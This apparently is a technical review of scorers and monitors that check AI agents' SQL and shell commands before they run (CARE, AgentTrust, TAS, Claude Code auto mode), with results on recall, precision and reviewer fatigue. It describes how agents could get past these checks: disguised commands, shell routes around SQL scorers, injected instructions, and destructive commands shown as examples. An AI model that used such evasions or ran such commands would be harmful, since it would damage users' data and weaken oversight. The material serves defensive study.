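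Without a limit on what the agent's database account can do, anyone who can influence the agent effectively has its access. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* describes a public chatbot whose database account could run any statement on any table, although its users had no direct access to the database. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives configurable access rights as one reason why model-written SQL needs less isolation than model-written Python. It also finds that having users approve each step is impractical, because the requests multiply with every question, every repetition by the agent and every database access.

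*SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that turns questions into PostgreSQL queries. The system uses a different control, setting the connection to read-only mode so that the database rejects writes even if the account has permission to make them. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* documentation, this mode blocks far more than the seven words in the AEGIS policy. It blocks changes to permissions, bulk loading of data from files, and EXECUTE when the prepared statement is a write. Temporary tables are exempt, so agents can still use them to store intermediate results.

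Read-only mode is only a default for the connection, and a statement can override it for a single transaction. An agent that can send any SQL could therefore switch it off, but it can't give itself a permission that its account lacks. A read-only account may still be able to change data by calling a function that runs with the permissions of the function's owner. Using both controls covers more cases than either alone.

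An agent with a shell can run SQL through a command-line database program, and a scorer that reads only the `query` field of `execute_sql` would miss it. The database still applies the account's permissions to that SQL, unless the agent can find the password for an account with more permissions on the same machine.

Queries that only read data can still do harm. In one of Yuan and colleagues' samples, AEGIS gives a low risk rating to a query for the names and e-mail addresses of up to 50 customers, and a read-only account would allow it too. Administrators can partly limit this because PostgreSQL requires read permission for every column that a query uses, according to a copy of its manual from begriffs open source. An account without permission for the `email` column couldn't run that query. A valid query can also use so much computing power that it slows the database for everybody, which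 *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) treats as an attack in its own right. *SQL Query Engine* returns at most 50 rows by default, but the database may still have to search millions of rows to find them. EXPLAIN can help with these queries because its plan includes an estimate of how much work they will take.

Many agents need to write to the database as well as read from it. An administrator can limit the account's permissions, for example by letting it delete rows from `orders` but not drop the table. But permission to delete from `orders` normally applies whether a statement deletes one row or all 48,000, so a scorer that checks the `WHERE` condition and estimates the number of affected rows is most useful for these agents.

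## Detecting destructive shell commands

A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and an agent with access to one can delete files as quickly as an agent with a database account can delete rows. But it is often harder to tell what a shell command will do from its text than it is for an SQL statement. `DELETE FROM orders` names the action and the table in one language that a parser can read. A shell command mostly names other programs, each with its own options, and the shell rewrites parts of the text before it starts them.

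### Why shell text is hard to judge

These invented commands are all ordinary, and the text of each leaves out something a scorer needs:

```
rm -r build
rm -r "$OUT"/*
bash cleanup.sh
```

`rm` deletes files, and `-r` makes it delete folders and their contents too. The first command deletes a folder called `build` in the shell's current directory. In a software project, that folder usually holds compiled output that a developer can regenerate in minutes, but elsewhere it could hold the only copy of somebody's work. The second command deletes the contents of the folder whose path is in the variable `OUT`. If `OUT` is empty, the path becomes `/*`, which covers everything at the top of the file system. The third command starts another shell to run commands from a file, so those commands don't appear in the tool call.

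In word expansion, the shell replaces `~` with the user's home directory, variables with their values, embedded commands with their output, and wildcards such as `*` with the names of matching files. According to *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019), word expansion can easily give a program too many or too few arguments. If a shell command uses a variable to specify what to delete, its parse tree contains that variable, whereas the parse tree of an SQL deletion would contain the table's name.

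A bug of this kind reached the public in 2015, in the Linux update script for Steam, Valve's game store. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues describe it in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*. The script tried to find its own folder and store the path in a variable, `STEAMROOT`. Hundreds of lines later, it ran `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`. If a user started the script from inside its own folder, the search failed, the variable stayed empty, and the script deleted every file the user had permission to delete.

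ShellCheck, a widely used checker for shell scripts, now has a rule for this mistake, *SC2115*, which recommends writing `${STEAMROOT:?}` so that the command fails if the variable is empty. But the rule matches only the form of the deletion, so ShellCheck still warns when an earlier line has ruled out an empty path. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compares two attempted repairs of the script that differ by one character. One runs the deletion only if the path isn't the top of the file system, and the other only if it is. ShellCheck can't distinguish the first, which is safe, from the second, which is disastrous.

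Lazarek, Lamprou and their team built SaSh, which simulates a script by representing unknown values with symbols and tracking what each command would do to a model of the file system. It found 115 of 116 known bugs in 61 scripts, compared with 42 for ShellCheck, and raised no false alarms on the repaired versions. It took less than a second to find 84% of the bugs, but 4.8 seconds to find the one in the Steam script, which is slow for a check that runs before every command. SaSh also has to consider every value that `STEAMROOT` might have on any user's machine. A pre-execution scorer has the advantage of checking a command that is about to run on a particular machine, so it could look up the variable's current value.

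### Canonicalisation and parsing in CARE

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster scorer for the shell commands of AI agents. The scorer rewrites each command into a standard form, scores it on several kinds of evidence, and passes it to a language model only if the evidence is inconclusive. The scorer receives the command, the agent's workspace location, and enough information about the file system to work out where paths lead, but not the user's request or the agent's earlier commands.

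The first stage, canonicalisation, rewrites equivalent forms of a command into one standard form before analysis. For example, `zsh -c "rm -r build"` starts a different shell to run `rm -r build`, so CARE removes the wrapper. It also standardises quotation marks and decodes some encoded text. Such variants can get past a check. A 2025 vulnerability report showed that rewritten commands could bypass the check for read-only commands in versions of Claude Code before 1.0.93.

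CARE makes a single pass with fixed rules and never executes any part of the command, because running an embedded command to see its output could cause the damage CARE is meant to prevent. It also keeps the original text, so later checks can search both versions.

CARE then parses the command into a tree and extracts the program names, options, paths and any instructions to write output to a file. It gives the command a structure score between 0 and 1 based on the most dangerous arrangement it finds. Feeding one program's output to an interpreter scores 1, an embedded command scores 0.3, and an ordinary chain of two programs scores 0.05.

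If parsing fails and the text contains a high-risk term, CARE denies the command. In a test on 65 dangerous commands, the parser failed on 11%. Liu and colleagues say CARE denied all of these by default, but its recall was 89%, the same as the share of commands that parsed, so it may have allowed the ones that didn't. As with SQL, holding every command that doesn't parse would be safer.

### What the command does and where

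Next, CARE looks up the program in a list of about 250 names and assigns the command to a class. These are some of the classes:

| Class | Base score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.00 | `ls`, `cat`, `grep` |
| Writing local files | 0.15 | `cp`, `mv`, `mkdir` |
| Unknown program | 0.35 | Any program not on the list |
| Network transfer | 0.40 | `curl`, `rsync` |
| Starting an interpreter | 0.60 | `bash`, `eval` |
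| Changing privileges or permissions | 0.75 | `sudo`, `chmod` |
| Destructive | 1.00 | `shred`, `mkfs` |

CARE raises the score, up to a maximum of 1, if the options make the command more dangerous. Extra rules cover programs with both safe and dangerous uses. For instance, `find` normally searches for files, but it can run another program on each file it finds.

The path score depends on the location and on whether the program reads or writes there:

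| Location | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Critical files, such as disk devices and stored password hashes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Secrets, such as cloud credentials | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| System folders, such as `/etc` | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Workspace and temporary folders | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Reading `/etc/os-release`, which identifies the operating system, scores 0.10. Adding a line to `/etc/profile` scores 0.70, because the shell runs that file when somebody logs in. A scorer that treated both the same would either block a routine query or miss a lasting change to the system. Reading a secret scores the same as writing one, since an agent that reads a password can pass it on. A command with several paths gets the highest of their scores.

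CARE resolves relative paths and links first, so a link inside the workspace doesn't hide a system folder. But the path score measures how sensitive a location is, not how hard its contents would be to replace. A folder of compiled output and the only copy of a report both score 0 if they are in the workspace. To tell them apart, a scorer would need to check whether a backup exists or a program can regenerate the files.

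CARE also compares the command with 139 patterns. Of these, 92 come from MITRE ATT&CK and 31 from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of Unix programs that people can misuse to get around security restrictions. Liu and colleagues wrote the other 16. The pattern score is the pattern's confidence multiplied by a weight for its source: 1.00 for ATT&CK, 0.85 for GTFOBins and 0.60 for Liu and colleagues' own patterns. If several patterns match, CARE takes the highest score. Only 19 of the patterns concern destruction. The others cover dangers such as stolen credentials, or programs that an agent downloads and runs.

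### The score and the rule that overrides it

CARE adds up the four scores with fixed weights:

score = 0.3 × class + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows commands that score below 0.15, denies those that score 0.35 or more, and treats those in between as uncertain. No weight is above 0.3, so one kind of evidence can't lead to a denial by itself. A command with a class score of 1 and no other evidence scores 0.30, so CARE treats it as uncertain even if it would wipe a disk. A structure score of 1 adds 0.10, so CARE would allow a command with no other evidence against it.

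To avoid leaving clear dangers to the judge, CARE denies an uncertain command immediately if it meets any of these conditions:

- A pattern from a public catalogue matches, with a score of at least 0.80.
- The class is one of the high-risk ones, with a score of at least 0.70.
- The command writes to a protected path, or reads or writes a secret.

The command with a class score of 1 therefore fails the second condition. A write to `/etc` with no other evidence scores 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 and fails the third. CARE checks these conditions only in the uncertain band, which starts at the lower threshold. If an operator raised that threshold from 0.15 to 0.25, CARE would allow the write to `/etc` without checking them. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this increase reduced recall from 76% to 48%.

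The conditions account for more denials than the upper threshold does. In the main test, CARE denied 170 of 549 commands, 94 because of the conditions, 20 because of the judge, and the other 56 because of high scores or failed parses.

### A harmless command that needs the judge

Liu and colleagues show how CARE handles a developer's command that copies a folder to another machine:

```
rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/

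Class (network transfer)               0.3 × 0.40 = 0.120
Path (workspace)                       0.3 × 0.00 = 0.000
Pattern (copy to another machine)      0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225
Structure                              0.1 × 0.00 = 0.000
Total                                               0.345
```

The total is 0.005 below the threshold for denial. The command meets none of the three conditions, because its pattern score is below 0.80, its class score is below 0.70, and it uses no protected path. CARE therefore sends the command, its score and the rules that matched to the judge, the language model Qwen3-Coder-30B, which is prompted to answer "dangerous" if it is unsure. The judge answered "safe", and the command ran.

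If the pattern score had been 0.77 instead of 0.75, the total would have been 0.351, and CARE would have denied the command without sending it to the judge. A difference this small means little, because people set the confidence values and Liu and colleagues say that the score isn't a probability.

The judge also can't determine whether `gpu01` belongs to the user. It would give the same score to a copy sent to an attacker's machine, unless the machine's name looked suspicious. A list of destinations from earlier harmless runs, like the one in *Agent-Sentry*, would be better evidence.

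### Results on the main test

Of the 549 commands in the main test, 220 are dangerous, mostly from public collections of security tests, and 329 are safe, mostly from a collection of everyday commands. Liu and colleagues tuned CARE on a separate set and kept closely related commands out of the test.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 85.64% | 2.32 ms |
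| CARE without the judge | 75.91% | 1.82% | 84.99% | 0.34 ms |
| Best static rule baseline | 57.27% | 0.30% | 72.62% | 0.02 ms |
| Language model on every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 73.09% | 45.90 ms |

The paper's summary gives the F1 and the false-positive rate but not the recall. It does describe the test set as balanced, so a reader can work out the recall. With equal numbers of dangerous and safe commands, a recall of r and a false-positive rate of f:

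F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

r = F1 × (1 + f) / (2 − F1) = 0.8564 × 1.0091 / 1.1436 ≈ 0.756

The table's figure is slightly higher because the set has about 1.5 safe commands for every dangerous one, not equal numbers of each. Multiplying f by that ratio gives 75.9%. The detector therefore misses 53 of the 220 dangerous commands, almost one in four, despite an F1 of nearly 86%.

When Liu and colleagues reduced the lower threshold from 0.15 to 0.10, recall rose to 96.8%, but the false-positive rate rose to 23.1%. So 46 of the 53 missed commands had scored between 0.10 and 0.15, along with 70 safe ones. An unknown program with no other evidence scores 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, so many of the misses probably involved programs that are not on CARE's list. An operator could add to this list the programs that a particular agent uses, which should catch more dangerous commands without holding every unfamiliar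 one.

CARE caught 23 of the 26 destructive commands (88.5%), and the static baseline, a reimplementation of another team's four-layer checker, caught 22. CARE's overall advantage came from other dangers, such as access to credentials, where it caught 92% and the baseline caught 47%. More than half of CARE's misses were commands that reached outside the workspace. Liu and colleagues call the category labels approximate, and with only 26 destructive commands, CARE's true recall on them could be from about 70% to 98%.

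Removing the path score reduced the static version's recall from 76% to 53%. Removing the class score reduced it to 42%, and removing the patterns reduced it to 61%. Removing the parse tree and structure score reduced it only to 73%, so CARE gains much more from knowing which program runs and where than from the command's grammatical structure.

The judge halved the static version's false positives, from six to three among 329 safe commands. The difference is only three commands, all harmless uses of `rsync`, and could easily be chance. The 95% interval for the judge's false-positive rate is about 0.2% to 2.6%. Most commands never reach the judge, so the median delay was only 0.24 ms, but the slowest 1% took about 50 ms or more on a server with four high-end graphics processors.

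Liu and colleagues also estimate how CARE would perform if 1% of an agent's commands were dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, CARE would stop 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless ones. More than half of the commands it blocked would be harmless, compared with 2% in the main test.

### Unfamiliar and disguised commands

Liu and colleagues then tested CARE on three other sets of dangerous commands, each paired with an equal number of harmless ones. For these sets, the paper reports F1 scores, which the formula above converts to recall.

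| Dangerous commands | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 69 misuses of programs left out when writing the rules | 59% | 13.0% |
| 123 published exploits | 54% | 8.1% |
| 250 disguised commands | 89% | 11.6% |

A separate table in the paper gives a recall of 90.8% for the disguised commands, with at least 84% for each of the five types of disguise. Liu and colleagues made the set by disguising 50 dangerous commands. The originals may have been easy to recognise, so the high recall doesn't necessarily mean that disguise makes an attack easier to detect.

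CARE did much worse on unfamiliar commands. On the published exploits, a baseline of just 22 patterns had 70% recall and a 1.6% false-positive rate, both better than CARE's. These exploits often contain stock destructive phrases that keywords can catch. CARE's extra analysis therefore does not guarantee better results on a new kind of attack.

The false-positive rates, at 8% to 13%, are also about ten times as high as in the main test, probably because the harmless commands were harder to classify. Liu and colleagues drew them from a pool of 547, of which 170, such as one that deletes old temporary files, contained dangerous-looking text. These rates may be the better guide for an agent that tidies up folders, which would be interrupted often if that many of its harmless commands were blocked.

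### Realised harm

The summary of *CARE* also reports a "realised harm" of 37.33%, which is the share of all 600 test commands that the scorer allowed and that ran successfully. Liu and colleagues collected the commands by giving Qwen3-Coder-30B prompts that asked for attacks, then ran them in an isolated container.

| Scorer | Realised harm | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.83% | 449 |
| CARE | 52.50% | 315 |
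| CARE without the judge | 37.33% | 224 |

The 37.33% comes from the static version, which has no judge, and the F1 of 85.64% comes from full CARE, which has one, so no single configuration achieved both. The 37.33% also isn't a miss rate, because a quarter of the commands failed to run even without a scorer. Of the 449 that ran without one, the static version stopped half and full CARE stopped 30%. A successful run doesn't prove that a command did damage, so Liu and colleagues recommend using the 37.33% figure only to compare scorers.

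Here the judge made CARE less safe. It allowed 92 commands that the static version would have blocked, and 91 of them ran successfully. The same model wrote and judged the commands, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this made it too lenient. They haven't tested a judge from another model family. They recommend the static version when preventing harm matters more than letting harmless commands through.

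### A second design without a parse tree

*AgentTrust*, from May 2026, describes a checker that matches shell commands and other tool calls against text patterns. It rewrites each command in nine ways to undo common disguises, but doesn't parse the command. A full parser would be complicated to build, and developers might be tempted to make it run embedded commands to see what they produce. AgentTrust applies 42 risk patterns and 170 rules to the original text and every rewritten version, then uses the most severe result, so a single strong match can block a command. A wrong rewrite can cause a false alarm, but it can't hide a danger in the original text. If nothing matches, AgentTrust allows the command.

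The rules give different verdicts for different paths. They should allow an agent to delete `./node_modules`, a folder of code that a developer can download again, but block it from deleting the top of the file system. The paper reports results for two sets of scenarios, with and without a language-model judge. A miss means that AgentTrust allowed, or only warned about, an action it should have blocked.

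| | 300 scenarios | 630 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, rules only | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Missed, rules only | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| False alarms, rules only | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Missed, with the judge | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, with the judge | 9.0% | 4.8% |

Elsewhere the paper reports 96.7% accuracy on the larger set. Neither set shows how well the rules work on new commands. The 300 scenarios were used to develop the rules, and accuracy on them rose from 44.3% with 22 rules to 94.0% with 68. The larger set came later, but its author added rules for scenarios that AgentTrust had missed and kept those scenarios in the test. CARE's recall fell to 54–59% on unfamiliar commands, so a large drop is plausible for AgentTrust too.

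On the larger set of 630 scenarios, canonicalisation, the rewriting step, reduced the share of actions that AgentTrust should have blocked but missed from 15.7% to 6.4%, or from 54 to 22 out of 344. About 95 of the 630 scenarios were disguised, far more than in ordinary use, so the average benefit would be smaller for an agent that isn't under attack. The step made no difference on the set of 300 scenarios, which included few disguises.

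AgentTrust's judge has the opposite effect to CARE's because it reviews different commands. CARE's judge reviews only commands that the static version would block, so it can only let more of them through. In the AgentTrust test, the judge, DeepSeek-V3, reviewed everything the rules had not blocked and could only make the verdict stricter. This nearly eliminated misses, but it raised the median delay on the 300 scenarios to about 1.5 seconds and caused more false alarms. The judge flagged some routine commands, including an `rsync` copy to a staging server much like the one CARE's judge allowed.

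## Combining signals into a score and a decision

Every scorer needs a rule that combines its signals into one score, and thresholds that turn the score into a decision. AgentTrust acts on the most severe match in a command, while CARE adds up weighted scores, so the two can reach different decisions from the same evidence.

### Four ways to combine signals

Suppose a scorer checks a call for four kinds of evidence and rates each from 0 to 1. In one call, a single signal is at 1 and the others are absent. In another, all four are at 0.3. Four common rules give these scores:

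| Rule | One signal at 1, three at 0 | Four signals at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest severity | 1 | 0.3 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Product of factors | 0 | 0.008 |
| Sum of costs | 1 | 1.2 |

Only the highest-severity rule ranks the call with the strong signal above the other. Under this rule, which AgentTrust uses, one badly written pattern is enough to block a harmless command. If each of AgentTrust's 170 detection rules wrongly matched one harmless command in 10,000, and the errors were independent, together they would flag 1.7% of harmless commands. The highest-severity rule also does not add signals together, so an e-mail with a name, a diagnosis and an outside recipient scores no higher than the worst of the three alone.

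A weighted sum dilutes a strong signal, so CARE needs its extra conditions to stop commands that are dangerous in only one respect.

Multiplying factors together works well when harm requires all of them. ToolMinimize calculates privacy cost this way, so an item that the tool needs has a privacy cost of zero, however sensitive it is. Multiplication is a poor way to combine independent warnings, because one absent signal reduces the whole score to zero. A designer can avoid this by giving each factor a minimum well above zero.

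A sum of penalties counts a strong signal in full, but it has no upper limit and tends to grow with the length of the call. Many minor details can therefore outscore one serious leak, as can happen in ToolMinimize.

### Why the scores are not probabilities

A scorer is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 35 of every 100 calls scoring 0.35 are harmful. None of the four rules produces calibrated scores. A sum of costs can exceed 1. The highest severity measures how bad the harm would be rather than how likely it is. CARE's score stays between 0 and 1, but Liu and colleagues tuned its weights and thresholds to separate dangerous commands from safe ones, which doesn't require the scores to match how often commands are harmful.

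Adding signals also counts some facts twice. In CARE's `rsync` example, both the class score and the pattern score rose because the command copies files to another machine.

An operator can calibrate a score by labelling a sample of the agent's calls, grouping them by score, and counting the harmful share in each group. The sample has to resemble real traffic. Suppose that on a test set that is half harmful, 90% of the calls in the top group are harmful. A score in that group is then nine times as common among harmful calls as among harmless ones. If one call in 1,000 is harmful in ordinary use, a call in that group is harmful with a probability of

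9 / (9 + 999) ≈ 0.9%

If about 1 in 1,000 calls is harmful, an operator has to label about 50,000 randomly sampled calls to find 50 harmful ones. Labelling a larger share of high-scoring calls than of low-scoring ones reduces this work, as long as the operator corrects for the uneven sampling.

Users' past approvals are easy to collect but make poor labels. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. A scorer tuned to match such approvals would allow actions that users approved without judging them safe.

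### The TAS score

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, describe a system called TAS and print its rule-based score in enough detail to work through by hand. TAS starts by looking for words in the tool's name. The printed examples are:

```
Safe     search, fetch, read, retrieve, summarize, translate,
         validate, lookup, browse, file_read
Danger   send, email, transfer, payment, execute, shell, delete,
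         publish, upload, credential, bypass, admin, exploit
```

TAS then joins all the argument values into one string. Danger words in this string add to the danger count, but at a discount. Patterns for identifiers and secrets produce a personal-data score between 0 and 1. TAS also marks the call as external if the string contains an e-mail address or web address outside the organisation's own domains. These results determine the call's level:

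| Level | Condition | Starting cost |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Danger count of at least 2, or at least 1 with an external address or a personal-data score above 0.3 | 12 |
| High | Any other call with a danger count of at least 1 | 6 |
| Low | A safe word in the name, no danger words, and a personal-data score below 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Medium | Everything else | 2 |

TAS multiplies the starting cost by three factors and adds a penalty for the tool's name:

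base cost = start × operation × destination × personal data + name penalty

- The operation factor is 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending over a network and 2.2 for an irreversible action.
- The destination factor is 1.8 for an external address and 1 otherwise.
- The personal-data factor is 1 + 1.5 × s^1.5, where s is the personal-data score.
- The name penalty is at most 2, for words such as "transfer", "payment" and "admin".

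No factor falls below 0.8, so an absent signal can't cancel a strong one. The base cost can range from 0.4 to about 121. These are the results for some simple calls:

| Tool | Content | Level | Calculation | Base cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | Harmless note to a colleague | Critical | 12 × 1.8 | 21.6 |
| `send_email` | Outside recipient, personal-data score 0.5 | Critical | 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.53 | 59.5 |
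| `execute_sql` | A SELECT | High | 6 × 0.8 | 4.8 |
| `execute_sql` | `DROP TABLE orders` | High | 6 × 2.2 | 13.2 |
| `run_query` | `DROP TABLE orders` | Medium | 2 × 2.2 | 4.4 |
| `search_records` | `DROP TABLE orders` | Low | 0.5 × 2.2 | 1.1 |

A harmless note to a colleague gets a higher risk score than deleting the orders table, because the name `send_email` contains two danger words and `execute_sql` contains only one. The note may even score above 21.6, since the patterns for personal data include e-mail addresses and every e-mail has a recipient.

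The last three rows assume that TAS recognises the statement as irreversible. Even then, the developer's choice of tool name changes the cost twelvefold, while the agent's choice between a SELECT and a DROP changes it less than threefold. AEGIS ranks content above the tool's name to prevent this kind of error.

TAS also counts some signals twice. If an agent uses a tool called `upload_file` to send a file within the organisation, the base cost is 6 × 1.8 = 10.8. An external address multiplies this by 1.8 and also moves the call from high to critical, so the cost rises to 38.9. Because TAS searches the joined string rather than the `to` field, a note to Dana that quotes a patient's private e-mail address would count as external.

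### From the base cost to a decision

TAS gets its final costs by combining these base costs with ratings from a language model, GPT-5 mini, and rescaling the results, but the paper doesn't give the formula. The model receives the tool's name, a shortened copy of the arguments and the features that the rules extracted. It returns a level, a reason and a score from 0 to 1. The rating could correct the odd ranking of the e-mail and the DROP, though the model can't rate anything past the point where TAS cuts off the arguments.

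The prompt for this model also has an optional line for the attacker's goal. A benchmark can supply that goal, but an operator facing a real attack doesn't know it. If Pan and colleagues filled in the line during their tests, the results overstate how well TAS would work in practice.

For each step, TAS samples 200 possible outputs, computes the cost of each, and averages the 11 highest, with slightly more weight on the very highest. It then compares the result with what remains of a budget for the whole task. When Pan and colleagues used an ordinary average instead, direct injection attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 72% of the time, up from 40%. The full system needs 2.3 times as much computation as an agent without a defence, mostly because of the sampling.

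Pan and colleagues also altered 10% of the ratings at random. These errors barely changed attack success, which rose from 45.2% to 45.6%, but the share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack fell from 63.6% to 59.4%.

### What the TAS error table measures

Pan and colleagues give the following error rates for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads:

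| Method | How it works | "False positives" | "Misses" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAS | Scores each step against a budget | 36.68% | 3.93% |
| Default | No defence | 43.26% | 47.51% |
| Progent | Enforces policies on tool calls | 37.28% | 46.51% |
| DRIFT | Updates its rules during the task and isolates injected text | 69.40% | 15.81% |
| Firewalls | Filters what goes into and comes out of tools | 47.21% | 12.74% |
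| Sentinel | Intercepts and audits sensitive operations | 89.81% | 4.96% |
| GuardAgent | Has a second agent check each action | 65.07% | 5.04% |

They conclude that TAS has a substantially lower false-positive rate than every other method and avoids the high miss rates of Firewalls, DRIFT and Sentinel. The table supports only part of this. Progent's false-positive rate is just 0.6 points higher than TAS's. Sentinel's miss rate is about one point higher than TAS's and is among the lowest in the table. Progent and the undefended agent have the highest miss rates.

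A bigger problem is that the columns are mislabelled. An agent with no defence flags nothing, so its false-positive rate should be 0% and its miss rate 100%, but the table gives 43.26% and 47.51%. Another table in the paper shows that, for all seven methods, the "false-positive rate" is exactly 100% minus the share of tasks the agent completed, and the "miss rate" is exactly the share of attacks that succeeded. The 36.68% therefore includes every task that GPT-4o failed for reasons unrelated to the defence, and the 3.93% leaves out attacks that would have failed anyway.

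TAS still performs well when measured by task failure and attack success. It prevented about 92% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks with it than without it. There is less room for improvement with a newer model, GPT-5.2, on which 6.8% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 1.4% with TAS. Task completion on that model was about 77% without a defence and 76% with TAS. Neither set of results measures how often TAS flags a harmless call, which an operator needs to know to plan for reviews.

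### Precision when harm is rare

With a true false-positive rate, an operator can work out what share of flagged calls will be harmful. If a share p of all calls is harmful, and the scorer has recall r and false-positive rate f:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Yuan and colleagues report perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1.2% for AEGIS. Suppose one call in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 calls, AEGIS would flag all 100 harmful ones and about 1,199 harmless ones:

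100 / (100 + 1,199) ≈ 8%

A reviewer would find one harmful call among every 13 flagged. The false-positive rate is based on only six false alarms, so precision could range from about 4% to 20%.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model reviews tool calls in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast first filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags a call, the model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step.

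| Scorer | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 in 100 | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 100% | 1.2% | 46% | 8% | 0.8% |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.91% | 46% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Auto mode, fast filter only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 68% | 17% | 2% |

AEGIS and CARE have the same precision even though CARE misses a quarter of the dangerous commands, because precision depends only on the share of commands that are dangerous (p) and the ratio of recall (r) to the false-positive rate (f). High precision therefore doesn't show that a scorer catches most of the dangerous commands.

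Auto mode's second stage clears about 95% of the filter's false alarms but also allows about 11% of the dangerous actions the filter caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

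The false-positive rate comes from 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, but the recall comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be roughly 10% to 30%. Unlike AEGIS and CARE, auto mode reads the user's messages as well as the tool calls. A version that read only the tool calls missed fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The share of an agent's calls that are harmful is the least certain number in these calculations. Liu and colleagues note that it can't be obtained from public collections of commands, so an operator has to estimate it from the agent's own logs.

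Even a low false-positive rate adds up over a long task. If errors are independent, a session of 100 harmless calls has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm at a rate of 0.4%, and a 70% chance at 1.2%. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on an agent's work using 300 everyday shell tasks, with up to five turns for each. The agent solved 65.3% of the tasks without a guard and the same share with CARE, which blocked four commands in all. With Granite Guardian, a general safety model that had flagged 46% of safe commands in CARE's main test, the agent was blocked 529 times and solved 49.3%.

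### What review queues do to reviewers

Sending flagged calls to a person helps only if that person rejects the harmful ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

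Anthropic makes auto mode, so it has an interest in this result. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and careful users would probably do better. Part of the decline may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly see more of them. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these factors to explain easily.

If a system held flagged calls for review instead of blocking them, and its scorer caught every harmful call, reviewers like these testers would still stop only 13.6% of the harmful calls. Adding the testers to auto mode would hardly help, because they rejected only six commands that auto mode allowed. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 89.6% of the harmful calls.

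Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Better evidence of fatigue is that many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

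*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links this habit to real damage. In a collection of 290 reports about agents harming users' files, problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent had automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same 80, the prompt showed a command without its effect. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever the script contains.

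More information does help reviewers, at a price in time. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 approval decisions each and varied what the prompt showed:

| The prompt shows | Harmful calls approved | Harmless calls approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact argument values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
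| Values, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Each version had only 20 participants, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Half of the calls were harmful, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. Reviewers of a real queue with 8% precision would have much less reason, and 12 decisions are too few to cause the fatigue that Anthropic measured. The times are still useful for planning. At 33.2 seconds each, the 1,299 calls that AEGIS would flag out of 100,000 would take 12 hours to review. At the study's error rates, reviewers would still approve 24 of the 100 harmful ones.

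Some evidence also suggests that reviewers relax over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, in which case approving more of it would be reasonable. Reviewing code also takes longer than approving a tool call, and the habit might form faster when decisions are shorter.

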